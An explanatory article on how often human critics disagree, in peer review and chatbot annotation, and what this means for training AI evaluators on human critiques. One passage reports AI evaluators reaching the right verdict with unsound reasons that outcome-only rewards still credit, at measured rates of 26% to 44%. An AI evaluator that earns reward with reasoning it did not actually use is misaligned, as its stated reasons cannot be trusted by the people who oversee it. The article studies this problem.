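# Disagreement between human critics and its consequences for training AI evaluators on human critiques

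## What human critiques are and how they supervise AI evaluators

A critique is a written assessment of what is right or wrong with a piece of work, usually with an overall judgment. Scientists write critiques of each other's papers in peer review, and AI companies pay people to write critiques of chatbot answers. Developers use these critiques to train and test AI evaluators, which are models that judge work and give written reasons. But two people who assess the same work often reach different verdicts, and even more often give different reasons. This disagreement limits how well any evaluator can match human critics and leaves open which critic it should match.

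Most AI evaluators are used to train other models. A language model writes answers, a second model (the reward model) grades them, and training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answers that get high grades. Older reward models output only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its judgment, so people can read and check its reasons.

### The parts of a critique

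Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, released a large set of critiques by more than 7,000 paid annotators. One prompt in the set was "Tourism marriage". The AI answered with a definition of destination weddings, a numbered list of eight aspects of them, such as cost and legal requirements, and ten popular places to hold one. In a three-sentence critique, an annotator wrote that the answer was mostly helpful and that it defined the term, explained its main aspects and named destinations. The annotator also wrote that some of it was generic and that the idea that a destination wedding can lead to "unique experiences" did not need its own bullet.

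The verdict is "mostly helpful", the fourth of five grades that run from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The annotator makes one point, meaning one separate criticism: the answer contains generic filler, with the bullet as evidence. The annotator doesn't state the flaw's severity, meaning how much it matters to the verdict, so a reader has to infer it from the mild wording and the loss of a single grade. Severity differs from validity, which is whether the point is true of the work. Someone could agree that the bullet is generic and still think this hardly matters in a reply to a two-word prompt.

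Two more annotators judged the same answer. One also found it mostly helpful but named no flaw in it, remarking only that the prompt left the context unclear. The other called it perfectly helpful. The three verdicts look similar, but only one annotator criticized the answer. Because of that criticism, an editor working from the critiques deleted the bullet.

### Why a verdict is not enough

People can quickly choose the better of two answers, and developers have collected huge numbers of these choices. They can use them to train an evaluator with an outcome reward, which the evaluator earns whenever its verdict matches the human one. But an evaluator that guesses at random earns this reward half the time, and every lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it.

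*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic rejected one for historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The AI evaluator picked the same winner, but it wrote that both answers were factually correct and that the winner had the better structure. An outcome reward gives the evaluator full credit here because it depends only on which answer the evaluator picked.

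They also measured how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique, and found rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. This was very rare on mathematics problems, since bad reasoning seldom produces the right number.

These percentages probably overstate how often the evaluators' reasoning was wrong. An evaluator's critique counted as flawed when another model found it too dissimilar to the human critique, so a critique could count as flawed even if it identified a real problem that the human had not mentioned. On 49 hand-labelled cases, this kind of measure agreed with the labels 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how it counted the overlap.

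Written reasons also contain information that a grade leaves out. For example, a reader can't tell from a low mark for factual accuracy which sentence in a long answer is false.

### How developers use human critiques

The most direct way to use human critiques is to train a model to imitate them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) started this line of work at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they fine-tuned language models on critiques that people had written of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws.

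For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to produce the human critique from the conversation and the AI's answer. They had about 82,000 answers with three critiques each, and kept all three so that the model would not overfit to a single reaction. The trained model's critiques also vary. The paper includes three of its critiques of one AI-written literature review, which it rated mostly helpful twice and partially helpful once. It criticized minor redundancy in one, excess length and too little on the challenges of medical AI in another, and off-topic references in the third. A model that imitates several critics can therefore produce a spread of opinion much like theirs, but imitation doesn't teach it which of its critiques is best.

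A human critique can also serve as a reference, with the evaluator earning a matching reward during training for raising the same points. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the evaluator writes a critique in its own words. A separate language model then extracts the core arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap. Enough overlap earns a bonus on top of the reward for the right verdict. The main limit on this approach is that most preference data comes without critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training comparisons. It trained a helper model on checklists of key points drawn from those critiques, then used that model to write checklists for the other 48,000.

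Finally, human critiques serve as an answer key for testing evaluators. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had GPT-5 split human critiques into separate points and drop vague remarks. They kept the cases with three to seven points. The evaluator under test lists its reasons, and a language model pairs them one-to-one with the human points. The evaluator's score is recall, the share of the human points it found.

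In one test case a user wanted short ads for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The human critique contained four points:

- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Answer A runs over 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose B, as the human did, so they are equally good judges by their verdicts alone. But o3 matched three of the human's four points, while o3-mini matched none. It instead cited as strengths B's emoji, its labelled options and the heading that gave its length as under 100 characters.

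The example favours written reasons, but it also shows a weakness of using human critiques as the answer key. The observation that B labels its options is true, though perhaps trivial, and it scored zero because it was not on the human list. An important discovery missing from the list would also have scored zero. The best of the 19 models in this test recovered only about 40% of the human points. Whether that is poor depends on how many of those points a second human would have raised.

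### Peer review as evidence

Peer review is the best place to study disagreement between critics, because several people criticise the same paper separately and in writing. Much of the data comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five reviewers read each submission. Each writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives an overall rating along with scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence.

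The conference then releases the reviews, and the authors answer them in a rebuttal. Reviewers may revise their text and scores. They then confer with the area chair, a researcher who oversees the paper, and give a final recommendation. Area chairs make the decision with more senior chairs, and they don't simply count votes. At the sister conference NeurIPS, chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel, but they do not require consensus.

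A peer review has the same parts as the three-sentence critique of the wedding answer, but many more of them. ICLR shows its reviewers an example of a review that recommends rejection. It gives four reasons for rejecting the paper, then lists eleven questions about missing experimental details and eleven imprecise passages. It ends with fourteen suggestions under a heading where the reviewer states that they "did not impact the score". That heading is an explicit severity judgment, but the reader has to guess how much each item in the two middle lists weighed.

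Scores from before the rebuttal measure independent disagreement better than later scores, because reviewers have not yet seen each other's opinions. Kargaran and colleagues found that 75% to 81% of scores never changed afterwards, and that the average gap between reviewers of the same paper shrank by 9% to 10%. They could not separate the effect of a good rebuttal from pressure to agree with the other reviewers. The public website overwrites the original scores, so they had to save a copy on the day of release. The 2026 round is an exception, because the organisers reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal after an attacker leaked reviewers' identities.

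ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers in that round. The organisers ran two detectors of machine-written text on the reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both detectors flagged as written entirely by a language model. So recent peer reviews are no longer written purely by humans.

Peer review is also an imperfect stand-in for paid annotation. Reviewers are researchers who bid on the papers they would like to read. HelpSteer3 required its annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and programming experience for code, with lower requirements for general questions. Annotators work for money, while reviewers work for recognition and under threat of penalties, since ICLR can reject the papers of a reviewer who ignores warnings about poor reviews. Even so, 22 of 27 area chairs interviewed for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) reported that reviewers often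 stopped participating after submitting their reviews.

The work being critiqued also differs. An ICLR submission has up to nine pages of main text, while the AI answers in HelpSteer3 that went on to editors averaged about 1,600 characters, or less than a page. NeurIPS asks reviewers to assess a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and they have no answer key for judgments such as whether a result is significant. Many chatbot tasks also lack an answer key, but some of their requirements are easy to check, like the character limit on the ads.

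### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two critics give the same verdict. Suppose that two reviewers each judge the same 100 papers (the numbers are invented):

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

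The two reviewers agree on 15 + 60 = 75 papers, so percentage agreement is 75%. But both reject most papers, so they would often agree even if they rejected papers at random at the same rates.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction by imagining that each critic tosses a weighted coin. Reviewer A's coin comes up "accept" 30% of the time and reviewer B's 25%. Both say accept in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and both say reject in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so chance alone produces 60% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

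κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If both reviewers had accepted half the papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalises a large gap between two critics more than a small one.

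Kappa also depends on how the data was cleaned. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included removing unreliable annotators and keeping only the three closest annotations per answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also after discarding outliers and the comparisons with the widest disagreement. The 0.706 and 0.89 figures describe cleaned data, so they overstate how much people agree when they read the same two answers.

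When critics give scores instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It expresses reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work being judged and not from who judged it:

ICC = (variance between works) / (variance between works + variance between critics of the same work)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the variance between papers is 1 and the variance between reviewers of the same paper is 2, the ICC is 1/3, or 0.33. Averaging several reviewers' scores increases reliability because it divides the variance between reviewers by the number of reviewers. With four reviewers, the reliability of the average score is 1 / (1 + 2/4), or 0.67. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all four share.

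*Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* points out that a more varied set of items inflates the ICC. In the example, adding a batch of very weak papers that raises the variance between papers from 1 to 4 would raise a single reviewer's ICC from 0.33 to 0.67, even though the reviewers are no better at telling decent papers apart.

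None of these measures applies directly to the individual points in a critique. Kappa requires a count of the cases where both critics said no. For criticisms, those cases would be all the flaws that neither critic mentioned, and nobody knows how many there are. Studies of overlap therefore often report a hit rate, the share of one critic's points that another critic also raised. A hit rate is not corrected for chance, and it depends on how many points the other critic made.

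## How often reviewers reach the same verdict

Two reviewers of the same paper agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from the manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half the papers they read, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5% of the papers, compared with 50% by chance.

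The true figures may be even lower, because larger studies reported less agreement. In the fitted model, reliability falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, arguing that small studies get published only if they find high agreement. Another possible reason is that small studies come from specialised journals whose reviewers think alike. The average reliability is 0.23 when larger studies are given more weight.

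Agreement between reviewers did not differ detectably between disciplines, although one might expect natural scientists to agree more than social scientists. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference either, but only three of the 44 results in that analysis came from journals that hid them.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured how often machine learning reviewers rank papers the same way, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer of paper X gave a higher score than one reviewer of paper Y, another reviewer of X and another reviewer of Y put the papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement arises because strict and lenient reviewers are assigned to different papers, so two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more often.

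This 61% matches the rate expected from the correlation of 0.34 between reviewers in the older journal studies. If scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation between two reviewers is r, the chance that they put two papers in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 61% for r = 0.34.

### Two committees for one conference

An area chair weighs several reviews to reach a conference decision, so agreement between individual reviewers doesn't show how much the decision depends on luck. NeurIPS has measured this directly twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

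In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both groups had experts in every area. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence guessed 20%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the outcome for the 166 papers that completed the process:

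| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees split on 43 papers, or 26%. Kappa follows from the same steps as before:

observed agreement = (22 + 101) / 166 = 0.741

chance agreement = (43/166 × 44/166) + (123/166 × 122/166) = 0.613

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

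This is about twice the average kappa for individual journal reviewers, as one would hope from committees with at least three reviewers per paper. But the experiment was small, with each committee accepting fewer than 50 of the papers, so Cortes and Lawrence could say only that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. Lawrence also acknowledged in a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, that the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates. They may have treated those papers more kindly.

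The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers, hid the duplication from the committees, and placed the two copies of each paper under different senior chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report on the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews. Both committees accepted 99, neither accepted 580, and they split on 203, or 23%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Consistency had barely changed since 2014, although submissions to the conference had grown more than fivefold.

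The 580 include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after reading the reviews. These count as agreements even though no committee ruled on them. Without them, the committees split on 26.6% of papers and kappa drops to 0.31. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so 23% is the fairer figure for all submissions.

Some authors may also have contributed to the different verdicts by favoring one copy of their paper. They were supposed to answer both sets of reviews with equal care, but some admitted to writing a detailed response only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented on that copy alone. Only two of those 50 were accepted, so complete neglect of one copy can't explain many of the 203 split decisions, though lesser neglect may have added some.

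### How 77% agreement can change half the list

The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, but each did not accept about half of the papers the other accepted. Agreement was high overall because the committees mostly agreed on rejections, which made up 580 of the 679 papers on which they agreed. Together the committees made 401 acceptances, and in 203 of these (50.6%) the other committee did not accept the paper.

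The general relationship is:

share of the list that changes = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate) = 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) = 0.51

The factor of 2 appears because each paper with a split verdict is on only one of the two acceptance lists. If the conference had accepted half of its submissions, the same disagreement on 23% of submissions would have changed only 23% of the acceptance list.

The machine learning researcher John Langford argued in Communications of the ACM that the 26% headline figure from the 2014 results understated the problem. He estimated that about 60% of accepted papers would fail a second review, using the acceptance rate of the whole conference. The duplicated papers had a slightly higher acceptance rate, and the actual counts give 49%.

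Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened under stricter and looser standards. Most accepted papers get a poster, and the conference selects a few for a "spotlight" or an oral presentation. Area chairs had noted which of their decisions could move up or down a level, so the team could raise or lower the acceptance threshold. The last column shows how much of the list would change if both committees picked papers at random.

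| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees agree | List that changes | Changes if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without the borderline posters | 16.0% | 79.7% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 77.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With the borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 70.6% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Percentage agreement is highest in the top row, even though the choice of papers there was closest to random. One committee picked 29 papers for orals and spotlights and the other picked 25, with only three in common. This is partly because chairs choose these papers for their broad interest as well as their scores, and judging broad interest is probably more subjective.

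The same arithmetic can make an AI reviewer look better than it is. A program that rejected every paper would have matched a 2021 committee's decision 77.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than the other committee did (77.0%), but its kappa would have been zero.

### Why the committees split

Many of the split decisions were borderline. Disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16% if a split counts as agreement whenever a chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. The organisers also showed chairs the other committee's reviews of the split papers and asked for their opinion. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. Responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the chairs who replied may have been the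 more careful ones.

Some splits arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, rather than because their tastes differed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so even three matching reviews didn't guarantee that another committee would agree.

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the 2014 splits in the individual scores. Their model divides each score into three parts:

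score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper

The variance in review scores had three parts: 1.28 from what all the reviewers of a paper shared, 0.24 from differences in leniency, and 1.27 from personal opinion. Leniency was therefore a minor problem, and after the conference corrected for it, personal opinion still accounted for half of the variation in scores. In a simulated conference with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, about 63% of accepted papers were accepted again in a rerun. The real figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error.

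They also cite the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores as support for the estimate of one half. But that estimate is for a single reviewer, and averaging should have raised the correlation well above it. With three reviewers on each side, the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer. So personal opinion probably made up more than half of the variation in scores, and NeurIPS reviewers seem to agree about as much as the journal reviewers in the meta-analysis.

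### Estimating disagreement from public scores

Duplicating 10% of submissions adds about 10% to the committee's workload, so conferences rarely do it. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to get the same information from scores ICLR had already published, using 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

The first of the method's three steps is to fit an ordered probit model, which assumes that every paper has a hidden quality and that each reviewer's impression equals this quality plus random noise. The model converts impressions into scores using cutoffs fitted separately for each year, since ICLR changed its rating scale several times. It then estimates how much of the variance in impressions comes from differences in paper quality, which is the intraclass correlation of the hidden impressions.

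In the second step, a model fitted to ICLR's real decisions predicts acceptance from the average and spread of a paper's scores. Finally, Huang simulates two new sets of reviewers for each paper and counts how often the predicted decisions differ.

The paper's share of the variance was highest in 2017, at 0.58, and lowest in 2021, at 0.38. In the other years it was between 0.41 and 0.48. When the simulated committees had as many reviewers as ICLR typically used that year, they disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

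Huang then compared the simulation for 2021 with that year's NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers and matching the acceptance rate. The real committees split on 26.6% of papers. Simulated committees of three split on 24.0%, within the margin of error. But NeurIPS papers that year usually had four reviewers, and simulated committees of four split on only 21.9%, too few to be explained by chance. These committees' average scores were also too similar, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.59 in the experiment.

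There are two likely reasons why the simulated committees agree too much. ICLR's public scores date from after the discussion, so any convergence it caused counts in the model as evidence about the paper. The simulated area chairs are also unrealistically predictable, because they always make the same decision on the same scores. When Huang added some randomness to their decisions, disagreement among committees of four rose to 25.7%, close to the real result. This randomness could therefore explain the whole gap, but the data don't show that it does.

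The comparison is also much better at ruling out consistent reviewers than noisy ones. When Huang set the paper's share of the variance to 0.7, the simulated committees disagreed on 11.5% of papers, far below the rate in the experiment. A share of 0.2 gave 25.6%, which fits the experiment well. The real committees' correlation implies a share of about 0.26 with four reviewers, or 0.32 with three. Huang's range of 0.38 to 0.58 therefore seems optimistic.

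Huang found no clear trend in disagreement over the nine years. With committee size held at two and withdrawn papers excluded, simulated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. Including withdrawn papers shrinks the rise to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. Withdrawn papers tend to have low scores, so two committees would easily agree to reject them. They grew from none in the 2017 data to 25% of submissions in 2025, and excluding more of them each year makes the remaining papers harder to agree on. Nine yearly figures are also too few to detect a modest trend.

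*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) argues that ICLR's decisions have become less consistent. It models a conference that accepts papers on their first-round scores, and cites an earlier estimate that an accepted ICLR paper's chance of being accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. All of these figures come from simulated reruns. The only real reruns, at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, gave nearly the same result as each other, though the 2014 one was too small to rule out a moderate change.

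### When all the papers are good

Some studies have found far less agreement than any of these. In 2018 Pier and colleagues asked reviewers to score 25 grant proposals in a mock panel and estimated the reviewers' reliability at zero. Others cited the result as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) object that all 25 proposals had already won funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Because the proposals differed so little, reliability would be low however careful the reviewers were.

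They demonstrated this with 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, from which they removed the weakest a few at a time. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 with all the applications included and reached zero once fewer than about 70% remained. The same thing happened with 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, where reliability started at 0.37. When they removed the strongest applications instead, the estimates didn't reach zero until fewer than about 45% remained.

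The standard statistical method estimates the variance between proposals by subtracting the disagreement among reviewers from the spread of the average scores, and it reports zero if the result is negative. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, it can easily report zero when the true variance is above zero.

Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration probably exaggerates the effect, because they ranked the applications by the same scores whose reliability they then measured. Removing the applications with low average scores narrows the spread of the remaining averages, including the part that was only noise, so the reliability estimate drops faster than it would if someone else had picked the best applications. The principle still holds, and the ICLR data show a milder version of it. When Huang left withdrawn papers out of the 2025 model, the share of the variance due to differences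 between papers fell from 0.43 to 0.37.

The objection refutes the claim that reviewers agree on nothing, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. Erosheva and colleagues describe agreement over the full range as good, at above 0.6, but that figure is the reliability of an average of three reviewers' scores. Their figures for a single reviewer, 0.34 and 0.37, are about the same as the 0.34 in the meta-analysis. The objection also doesn't apply to the NeurIPS experiments, which drew their papers at random from all submissions.

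Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations among papers accepted in 2014 (0.05) and a weak correlation among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might make finer distinctions among the best proposals if that were their only task, but they had no data to test this.

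Annotators who compare answers from two strong chatbots often have to choose between two good ones. Low agreement on which is better could then reflect how close the answers are in quality more than how careless the annotators were. Whatever the cause, an AI evaluator trained on those verdicts has to learn from inconsistent judgments.

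## How often critics raise the same points

Two reviewers can both reject a paper for different reasons. In peer review, most of the criticisms in one review don't appear in another review of the same paper. The share that do depends heavily on how researchers count, and published results range from reviewers typically sharing no points to reviewers agreeing in more than 90% of cases.

### Counting shared points

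To measure overlap, researchers split each critique into separate points, decide which points in the two critiques mean the same thing, and count the matches. In this invented example, two reviewers criticise a paper about software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays:

| Category | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All the X-rays come from one hospital | The software may not work at other hospitals |
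| Comparisons | The paper leaves out the best existing software | The radiologists in the comparison had too little time |
| Statistics | The accuracy figure has no margin of error | Accuracy is misleading because few of the patients had pneumonia |
| Writing | Equation 2 contains an undefined symbol | The labels in the third figure are too small |

If two points match whenever they fall into the same category, the overlap is 100%. If points match only when they describe the same problem, only the two about hospitals match, and the overlap is 25%. A strict researcher might reject even that match, because A describes the data while B predicts a failure, and the overlap would then be zero.

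Knowing that two critics made the same specific point is more useful than knowing that their criticisms fall into the same category. Reviewers A and B both criticize the statistics, but adding a margin of error would satisfy A without answering B's objection that accuracy is the wrong measure. An AI evaluator that has learned only to complain about statistics hasn't learned to make either criticism.

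The measured overlap also depends on the formula. The hit rate here is 1/4 = 25%. The Jaccard index divides the number of matches by the number of distinct points across both critiques, which gives 1/7 = 14%. If reviewer B had made ten points, still with one match, A's hit rate would stay at 25%, but B's would fall to 10% and the Jaccard index would fall to 1/13, or 8%.

Splitting thousands of reviews into separate criticisms and matching them by hand takes too long, so recent studies use language models. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to list the criticisms in each review, ignoring praise. GPT-4 then compared two lists, paired the points that matched and rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. Its matching was too lenient, so the team kept only pairs rated 7 ("strongly related") or higher.

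The team then checked both steps by hand. In a sample of 639 reviews, 97.7% of the points GPT-4 listed were correct, and it found 96.0% of the points it should have. Matching was less accurate. In a sample of 12,035 possible pairs, 77.7% of GPT-4's matches were correct, and it found 87.8% of the true matches, so it reported too many overall. If these error rates hold throughout the data, the true overlap is 0.777/0.878, or about 88%, of the reported overlap.

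Even people don't always agree on whether two points match. When three people labelled the same 800 pairs of points, any two of them gave the same answer 89.8% of the time. GPT-4 had matched half of these pairs, so labelling them at random would have produced about 50% agreement.

Splitting reviews into lists of flaws can also create disagreement where none exists. In *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, listed the flaws in the same reviews twice with the same instructions. The two lists overlapped by only 68%. Researchers who checked the model's work found that 90% of the listed flaws were proper ones, but the model had missed at least one important flaw in a quarter of the reviews. A review could therefore seem to differ from a copy of itself, so some of the measured disagreement between critics is measurement error.

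### Overlap between peer reviewers

In a 1990 article, Fiske and Fogg examined 402 reviews of 153 papers. Two independent reviews of the same paper typically had no criticism in common, according to Armstrong and Hubbard (1991), in *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*

This result implies a low hit rate, but not necessarily zero. If a reviewer makes five points, and each has the same independent chance of appearing in the other review, then more than half of review pairs will share no points when that chance is below about 13%.

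Liang and colleagues found considerably more overlap. They analysed 8,745 reviews of 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family, and about 6,500 reviews of 1,709 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Their main question was whether GPT-4's feedback on a paper resembles a human reviewer's, so they compared pairs of humans as a baseline:

| Papers | Hit rate between two humans | Hit rate between GPT-4 and a human |
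|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 28.6% | 30.9% |
| ICLR, all papers in the sample | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| ICLR, accepted as orals | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| ICLR, accepted as spotlights | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| ICLR, rejected | 43.8% | 47.1% |

The abstract gives 43.8% as GPT-4's overlap with humans on rejected papers, but the results section gives the same figure as the overlap between two humans, which fits the other figures in that section.

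To keep the comparison fair, the team counted only the first N points in the first human's review, where N is the number of points GPT-4 made about the same paper. The results were similar without this limit. Correcting for GPT-4's excess matches would make the human overlap about 25% for the Nature journals and 31% for ICLR.

Hardly any of this overlap comes from generic complaints that would fit any paper. When the team compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviews of a different paper, the hit rate dropped to 0.4% for the Nature journals and 3.9% for ICLR. This result suggests that specific points rarely match by chance, although the team didn't run the test on pairs of humans.

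The difference between Nature and ICLR is probably due to which papers were sampled. The Nature data contains only accepted papers, while 46% of the ICLR sample was rejected or withdrawn. Overlap between human reviewers was lower on ICLR's orals and spotlights than on the Nature papers. Orals and spotlights make up a larger share of the ICLR sample than of all ICLR submissions, so the overlap for a typical submission is probably somewhat above 35%.

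Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which several reviewers notice. Another possible reason is that reviewers write longer lists of criticisms for weak papers. The team limited only the first list, and a longer second list gives each point in the first more chances to match.

Reviewers are also more likely to share some points than others. When GPT-4 was used as an extra critic, it raised 11% of the points that only one human had made in the Nature data, 21% of those that two had made and 32% of those that three or more had made. For ICLR, the figures were 15%, 26% and 39%. GPT-4 was also more likely to repeat points from the first quarter of a human's list (21%) than from the second (17%). Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that critics agree more on major problems, since reviewers may put these first. But critics may also repeat a point because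 it is easy to notice, even if it isn't important.

Overlap looks much higher when researchers compare a critique with a whole panel of reviewers instead of just one. For the Nature papers, 58% of GPT-4's points matched at least one human reviewer's, almost twice the share that matched an individual reviewer's. For the ICLR papers, the figure was 77%. The ICLR papers had more reviews each, 3.8 on average compared with 2.8, so GPT-4's points had more chances to match.

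### How many flaws only one reviewer finds

Phan and colleagues used 600 papers from three machine learning conferences: ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2025. Each paper had its original human reviews, and the team added reviews by five AI systems. They then built a shared list of flaws for each paper in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite listed the flaws in every review, drawing on the summary, weaknesses and questions.
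2. The same model read the paper and judged whether each flaw was valid.
3. It merged the valid flaws that described the same problem, and labelled each one as critical, such as an error in a proof, or minor, such as a typo.

One reviewer was enough to put a flaw on the list, and the model had no information about how many reviewers had raised it. Of the listed flaws that humans had raised, 83.6% were each raised by only one reviewer.

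This figure isn't the opposite of a hit rate, because it counts each flaw once regardless of how many reviewers raised it. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that each paper had four reviewers who made equally many points. Out of 1,000 different flaws, 836 came from one reviewer. Suppose that exactly two reviewers raised each of the other 164:

points made = 836 + (2 × 164) = 1,164

points that another reviewer also made = (2 × 164) / 1,164 = 28%

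points that one particular other reviewer also made = 28% / 3 = 9%

If three reviewers had raised each repeated flaw instead, the last figure would be 25%. Both estimates are below the 35% that Liang and colleagues found for ICLR. The 9% estimate also fits Fiske and Fogg's earlier result, since at that rate most pairs of five-point reviews would share no points.

The studies probably differ mainly in what they count as the same point. GPT-4 matched points too freely, while the method of Phan and colleagues may leave some duplicates unmerged. In one case their paper describes, removing duplicates cut the list of flaws for an ICML submission from 52 to about 24. If duplicates remain in the lists behind the 83.6% figure, some flaws that two reviewers raised will count as two flaws with one reviewer each.

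The contrast is even larger between human and AI reviewers. On that ICML submission, the three humans together found 11 valid flaws. One of the AI systems also found 11, only two of which the humans had found. On an ICLR submission, the humans together and the same AI system found 14 each, with none in common. Phan and colleagues chose these two papers to show how humans and AI complement each other, so they aren't typical. Still, overlaps of 18% and zero are far below the 77% of GPT-4's points that matched at least one human reviewer's in the earlier ICLR data.

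AI assistance may also have increased the overlap between the human reviewers' criticisms. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 21% of reviews at recent conferences involve some help from a language model. Two reviewers who consult the same model could receive the same criticisms from it.

In peer review, a second reviewer probably repeats between a tenth and a third of the first reviewer's points, more for weak papers and less for strong ones. The evidence doesn't support a single number.

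### Whether the unshared points are valid

Phan and colleagues found little evidence that most points made by only one reviewer are mistakes. Their model accepted 94.2% of the flaws that a single reviewer had raised and 96.4% of those that several had raised, a difference that is small but too large to be chance. A developer who dealt with low overlap by keeping only the points that two critics share would therefore probably discard many valid ones.

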